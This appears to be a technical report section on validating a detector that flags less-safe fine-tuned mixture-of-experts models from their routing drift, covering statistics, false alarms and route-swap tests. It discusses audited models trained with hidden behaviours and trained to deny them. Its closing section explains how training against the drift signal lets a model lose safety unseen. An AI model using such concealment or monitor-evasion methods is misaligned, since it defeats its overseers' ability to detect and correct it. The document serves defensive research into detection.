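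A model with added safety tuning may be the hardest control. In Kim and colleagues' harmful fine-tunes, routing drifted by less than about 0.003 nats on average. When Liang and colleagues trained all of OLMoE's weights to refuse reworded harmful requests, routing diverged from the original by 0.022 to 0.054 nats. The two studies used different prompts and may have averaged differently, so the gap is only approximate. But a detector with a threshold between those figures would flag the model trained to refuse more and miss the harmful fine-tunes, which refuse less.

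### Drift that is specific to harmful prompts

Matched prompts can remove some of the drift that any training causes. Let *x*ᵢ be a harmful prompt and *y*ᵢ a harmless prompt on the same topic, and let *d* be the routing drift between the original model and the copy on one prompt. The specific drift over *m* pairs is

*S* = (1/*m*) Σᵢ [*d*(*x*ᵢ) − *d*(*y*ᵢ)]

Suppose a harmless fine-tune produces an average drift of 0.0010 on harmful prompts and 0.0009 on harmless ones, and a harmful fine-tune produces 0.0016 and 0.0009. Drift on harmful prompts is then 1.6 times as large after the harmful fine-tune as after the harmless one, while *S* is seven times as large (0.0007 against 0.0001).

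The pairs must match closely for this to work. If the harmful prompts were mostly about chemistry and the harmless ones about cooking, a copy fine-tuned on chemistry lessons could have a high *S* and still be safe. Zhang and colleagues list three things to preserve when rewriting a harmful prompt as a harmless one: its subject and main entities, the type of request, and its wording and sentence structure. This is hard to do, and some of their printed examples change the topic along with the aim. A validation would need several hundred pairs and a separate check that people who see only the topic can't tell the harmful prompt from the harmless one.

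The closest existing measurement is in *RASET*. Altering a few experts changed routes more on harmful requests than on coding and translation, with a gap in divergence of roughly 0.05. This gap is a specific drift, but the topics were not matched and there was no harmless fine-tune for comparison. Kim and colleagues could calculate *S* by running harmless prompts through the copies they already have.

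Subtraction doesn't fully correct for the amount of training, because the Kullback-Leibler divergence grows roughly with the square of the change in the routing weights. If harmless training shifts the weights twice as far, drifts of 0.0010 and 0.0009 become 0.0040 and 0.0036, and *S* rises from 0.0001 to 0.0004. Controls with the same amount of training deal with this. The tester can express a copy's specific drift relative to them:

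*z* = (*S* − *μ*) / *σ*

Here *μ* and *σ* are the mean and standard deviation of *S* over harmless fine-tunes of the same model. A value of 3 means the copy's specific drift is three standard deviations above that mean. A high value is a reason to test the copy's behavior, but the sign of *S* still can't be used to tell whether safety rose or fell, because extra safety tuning could also change routes more for harmful prompts than for harmless ones.

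### Repeated runs and unfamiliar models

Running an unchanged model twice can produce a drift above zero. *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* (2025) explains that the software used to train a model and the software used to generate text with it can route the same input to different experts. An auditor who recorded the original's routes in one program and the copy's in another would include this difference in the measured drift. The noise floor should therefore come from comparing the original with itself under every combination of software, hardware and precision that real audits would involve.

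Training runs also vary, even with the same data. *AME-TS* repeated each fine-tune five times, with learning rates drawn from a fixed range, and reported confidence intervals for routing consistency. A routing detector for a language model needs the same kind of repeated runs and intervals. These runs need not take much compute. Kim and colleagues report that fine-tuning OLMoE on summaries took about 13.5 minutes on average over ten trials, so 40 control runs would take about nine hours on the same hardware. Large models would need far more compute.

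The number of independent controls limits how low a false-alarm rate a tester can claim. If a detector flags none of 29 independent controls, we can be 95 per cent confident that its false-alarm rate is below 10 per cent, because a detector with a 10 per cent rate would flag none of them with probability 0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.047. Twenty-nine runs on the same dataset with different random seeds are much less informative than 29 runs on different datasets, since a harmless dataset that triggers a false alarm once will probably do so again.

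The final test should use model families and methods of reducing safety that were not used to build the detector. A tester might choose the layers, prompts and threshold using harmful fine-tunes of OLMoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, then keep these fixed and test on directly edited copies of Qwen3-30B-A3B. The *z* score helps because raw drift isn't comparable between a model with 64 experts per layer and one with 128. Computing it requires some harmless fine-tunes of each new family, but no unsafe ones.

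### Audits of deliberately altered models

The most developed test of this kind comes from a different area of auditing. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering users or favoring one country's interests. They trained four models for each behavior, teaching it through either example conversations or documents describing it, and using one of two kinds of further training to stop the model from admitting to it.

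An AI agent then investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. At the end of each run, the agent made ten guesses about the hidden behavior, and a classifier checked whether any was right. A tool's value is its uplift, or how much more often the agent succeeds with it than with ordinary conversation alone.

Using ordinary conversation alone, the auditing agent found the behavior in 35.5 per cent of runs. The best tool, which generates many varied openings and has the model continue them, raised this to 58.0 per cent without reading the model's internal activity. Tools that do read it, including sparse autoencoders, raised the average from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on the models that were easiest to audit. On models trained more strongly against admitting the behavior, they lowered the agent's success rate by 3.5 to 3.8 points compared with conversation alone. Tests on only the easy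 models would have favored tools that reduce success on the difficult ones, which is a good reason to validate a detector on copies whose safety was reduced in different ways.

Sheshadri and colleagues developed their tools on 12 of the models so they could adjust settings without running the full test each time. But the reported results seem to include those 12. One of their two main examples, in which a sparse autoencoder raised the agent's success from 1 run in 16 to 8 in 16, concerns a behavior and a type of training from the development set. Researchers validating a detector for lost safety should report results separately for the model copies they used to develop it.

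Their design also gives no estimate of the false alarm rate, because every model they audited had a hidden behavior. An agent that always made ten plausible accusations would not be penalized for the nine wrong ones. A test of a detector for lost safety would need to include many unaltered or harmlessly altered copies of the model, and the tester should not know which copies are which until the detector's output is final.

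*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) checked whether such models have the behaviors their makers intended. Before testing their method, the researchers set two conditions for 13 AuditBench models. A model had to show its behavior on more than 50 per cent of the prompts meant to trigger it. It also had to lead an unaltered Qwen3-14B by a margin whose 95 per cent confidence interval had a lower end above 20 percentage points. Only seven models met both conditions. Setting the conditions in advance prevented the researchers from choosing models that suited their method.

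The method then worked on all seven, but these were the clearest cases. A test for lost safety should keep the copies with weak effects and report them separately, because ordinary prompts easily reveal a large loss of refusals. *AuditBench* and this follow-up both used dense models, so neither tested a routing signal. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) adds that results from auditing games vary with how researchers trained the behavior into the model, and that it is unclear whether a tool that helps in these games also helps with behaviors that arise naturally.

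### Cheaper tests that routing would have to beat

The simplest baseline is the probability that the model begins with a refusal. *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models* calculates a refusal score from a small set of words that commonly open refusals:

refusal score = ln(total probability of those words) − ln(total probability of all other words)

In the earlier example, the score falls from 4.6 to 0.4 when the probability of refusing falls from 99 to 60 per cent. Calculating the score requires no access to the model's experts, and anyone who has processed the prompts to record routes can get it from the same run with almost no extra computation. The score is less useful for models that reason before answering or always begin in the same way, and routing has a better chance of adding information for these models.

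A second baseline for the detector is a larger behavioral test. Suppose the original model never gives harmful answers and a copy gives them 1 per cent of the time. With 1,000 answers from each model, the exact test described earlier detects the difference about 97 per cent of the time, compared with 0.3 per cent for 100 answers. Finding a change that a 100-prompt test misses is therefore weak evidence that a routing detector is better than behavioral testing. A fair comparison gives both methods the same computing budget, though routing still has some advantage because recording routes on a prompt doesn't require the model to write an answer.

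Of the baselines, a probe on hidden states needs the access to the model most similar to what a routing detector needs. A probe is a simple classifier, usually linear, trained to predict something from a model's internal activity. The tester could train one on the original model to separate harmful from matched harmless prompts, then apply it to the copy and measure how much the separation shrinks. Another probe could predict whether the model will refuse. If probes work as well as routing for detecting reduced safety tuning in new models, the main remaining reason to use routing is convenience.

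All these methods should run on the same copies. Testers can summarise each method by the probability that it scores a randomly chosen less safe copy higher than a randomly chosen control, which is 50 per cent for a useless method. They can also fit a model that predicts each copy's condition from the baselines alone, add the specific drift, and check whether predictions on new copies improve. Routing could be worth recording even if it is the weaker signal, as long as it detects less safe copies that the other methods miss.

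### How many alarms would be right

Suppose a company hosts 1,000 fine-tuned models, of which 20 have reduced safety. A detector catches 90 per cent of those and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the rest.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduced safety | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Safety intact | 98 | 882 | 980 |
| Total | 116 | 884 | 1,000 |

Only 18 of the 116 alarms are right, or about 16 per cent. The detector isn't especially bad. Safe models simply outnumber unsafe ones by 49 to 1, so a small error rate among them produces most of the alarms. In general, if a share π of models has reduced safety, the share of alarms that are right is

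(sensitivity × π) / (sensitivity × π + false-alarm rate × (1 − π))

The false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 1.8 per cent for half of the alarms in this example to be right. Demonstrating a rate that low would require about 160 independent controls with no false alarms. At 13.5 minutes each, training these controls would take about 36 hours for OLMoE.

The detector could still be useful for screening. If the company runs an expensive behavioral test only on the 116 flagged models, it tests 88 per cent fewer models but misses two unsafe ones. A second detector with the same error rates could narrow the list further. If its mistakes were independent of the first detector's, about 16 unsafe and 10 safe models would remain, so 62 per cent of the flags would be correct. But detectors based on routing and on hidden states probably make many of the same mistakes, because the same harmless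 fine-tune can disturb both signals.

The share of alarms that are right also depends heavily on how common reduced safety is. If 200 of the 1,000 models had reduced safety, 69 per cent of the same detector's alarms would be right. That rate of reduced safety could be realistic for a service that fine-tunes models on customers' data, since even harmless data can reduce safety. In a validation with equal numbers of safe and unsafe copies, 90 per cent of alarms would be right, which is much higher than either company would see in practice.

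### Swapping weights and routes

A detector can work even if changes in routing don't cause the loss of safety, as long as the two occur together. But a signal that is only a side effect may disappear under a different training method, so it helps to know whether the routing changes contribute to the loss. The direct test runs both the original and the altered weights with each model's expert choices, giving four conditions.

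The tester records which experts each model selects for every prompt token, then forces each model to use the other's selections. Two published training methods show that this is practical. *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (2025) describes routing replay, which fixes the selected experts during training while other weights change. *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* describes a method that records expert choices while a model generates text and reuses them in the training software.

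The refusal rates below are invented to show four possible outcomes.

| Original weights, original routes | Original weights, altered routes | Altered weights, original routes | Altered weights, altered routes | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 40% | 95% | 38% | The changed routes account for the loss |
| 98% | 97% | 41% | 38% | The changed weights account for it, and routes hardly matter |
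| 98% | 40% | 41% | 38% | Either change alone is enough |
| 98% | 95% | 96% | 38% | The loss needs both changes together |

Routing drift would be a well-founded signal in the first case and an incidental one in the second. In the third case, changed routes would be dangerous even though restoring them would not help. In the fourth, restoring either part would repair the model.

Existing studies have tested some of these conditions. Kim et al. and Liang et al. both ran altered weights with the original routes, and in each case behavior moved back towards the original model's. Liang et al. didn't run the original weights with the trained model's routes. That test would show whether the new routes can make OLMoE's answers much safer by themselves or only together with the retrained weights.

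Restoring the original routes can also make a model refuse less. Zhang and colleagues found that some changes to Mixtral's hidden states reduced refusals more when the expert choices stayed fixed. A test based on the assumption that the original routes are always safer would give misleading results in such cases.

"Altered weights" covers attention and shared experts as well as routed experts, so the second outcome wouldn't show that safety is located in the experts. The tester should also say whether the forced model uses its own routing weights for the chosen experts or the other model's, because the small drifts Kim and colleagues found are mostly in those weights. Routes recorded from one model match the other's tokens only while both models process the same text. Forcing routes on the prompt and then comparing refusal scores avoids this problem, but forcing them throughout an answer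 requires a prewritten answer.

### Testing routes the model did not choose

Forcing unfamiliar routes could reduce refusals simply by disrupting the model, so the swap needs a control with routes that differ just as much but come from no altered model. *When Are Experts Misrouted?* shows how to evaluate such alternatives. Its method, counterfactual routing analysis, keeps all the weights fixed and asks how well the model would have done with other experts:

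1. Take a token in a solution already known to be correct, and choose one layer.
2. Add random noise to the scores of the 32 highest-ranked experts and pick the top *k*. Repeat this 32 times to get 32 alternative routes with the same number of experts.
3. Replace the model's own route with each alternative in turn and run the rest of the model.
4. Compare the probabilities that the routes give to the next word of the solution.

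The study grouped tokens by the average probability that the alternative routes gave the correct next word. In the last layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B, about 79 per cent of tokens had an average above 0.9. On these tokens, the model's own route gave the correct word a probability of 99.6 per cent, and the best route tested gave 99.8. On the 7 per cent of tokens with an average of 0.5 or less, the figures were 40.2 and 60.6 per cent. The best of 33 routes can't do worse than the model's own, which is one of them, so the ranking is better evidence than the gap. The model's own route came first on only 0.8 per cent of these uncertain tokens, while a random pick would come first on 3 per cent. The study found similar gaps on uncertain tokens in gpt-oss-20b, DeepSeek-V2-Lite and OLMoE.

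It attributes this to the training loss, which depends only on the experts that ran, so the router never learns whether others would have done better. If so, harmless fine-tuning could shift routes on uncertain tokens without making the model worse, and this drift would be noise for a detector. On confident tokens, changing the route in one layer rarely makes much difference. If refusals behave the same way, most small changes of route would not reverse a firm refusal, and drift would matter mainly on prompts where the model was already close to answering.

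To adapt the method, a tester would run the original model on a harmful prompt with the altered model's route, and then with each of 32 random routes that swap the same number of experts. The tester would measure how each route changes the refusal score at the end of the prompt. If the altered model's route lowered the score more than all 32 random routes, the probability of that happening by chance would be 1 in 33 for a single prompt. If it ranked in the middle, the loss of refusals would look like general disruption.

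The published analysis changes one layer at a time. According to its limitations section, effects might add up or cancel when several layers change together. This matters for fine-tuning, which shifts routes slightly in many layers. The random routes for a safety test should therefore change all the layers at once, with about as many swaps in each layer as the altered model made.

### Training against the signal

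A training penalty on routing drift, such as Kim and colleagues', can make drift useless for monitoring safety. In ordinary fine-tuning, drift can reveal lost safety because the same weight changes cause both. Training that penalizes drift favors weight changes that the router doesn't respond to, including any that reduce refusals. The model can then become less safe while the penalty keeps drift low.

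The penalty made models safer in most of Kim and colleagues' tests, but the OLMoE version trained on SQL still had a harmfulness score of 17. A detector calibrated on unpenalised copies might well fail to flag it. Measuring drift in the penalised copies from *RASET*, which also lost some safety, would show directly how often a detector misses such cases.

*AuditBench* tested a related signal in the text, whether models with hidden behaviors admit to them when asked. At first, they often did. Sheshadri and colleagues then trained the models not to, and the more effective of the two methods explicitly penalised admissions. The models admitted to their behaviors far less often but continued to show them, so asking became a much weaker test. An internal signal such as routing might be harder to separate from behavior than an admission is. No study here has tested this for routing, but a router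 ignores a large number of directions, so there are many ways training could separate routing from behavior.

The same problem can arise without a penalty in the training loss. A developer also selects for low drift by training 20 copies and releasing the one that drifts least, or by adjusting the learning rate until the alarm stops. The effect is weaker because choosing among 20 copies exerts less pressure than hundreds of training steps with the penalty.

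Developers who want both the protection and the monitor could reserve some measurements for the monitor. Kim and colleagues' penalty uses the last token of 100 harmful instructions, so a monitor could use other harmful topics and earlier tokens, though the penalty will probably reduce drift there too because the same weights produce it. A behavioral test that played no part in training or model selection is a safer check. The validation should include copies trained with the penalty, including some that still lost safety, and report how many of the unsafe copies the detector catches.
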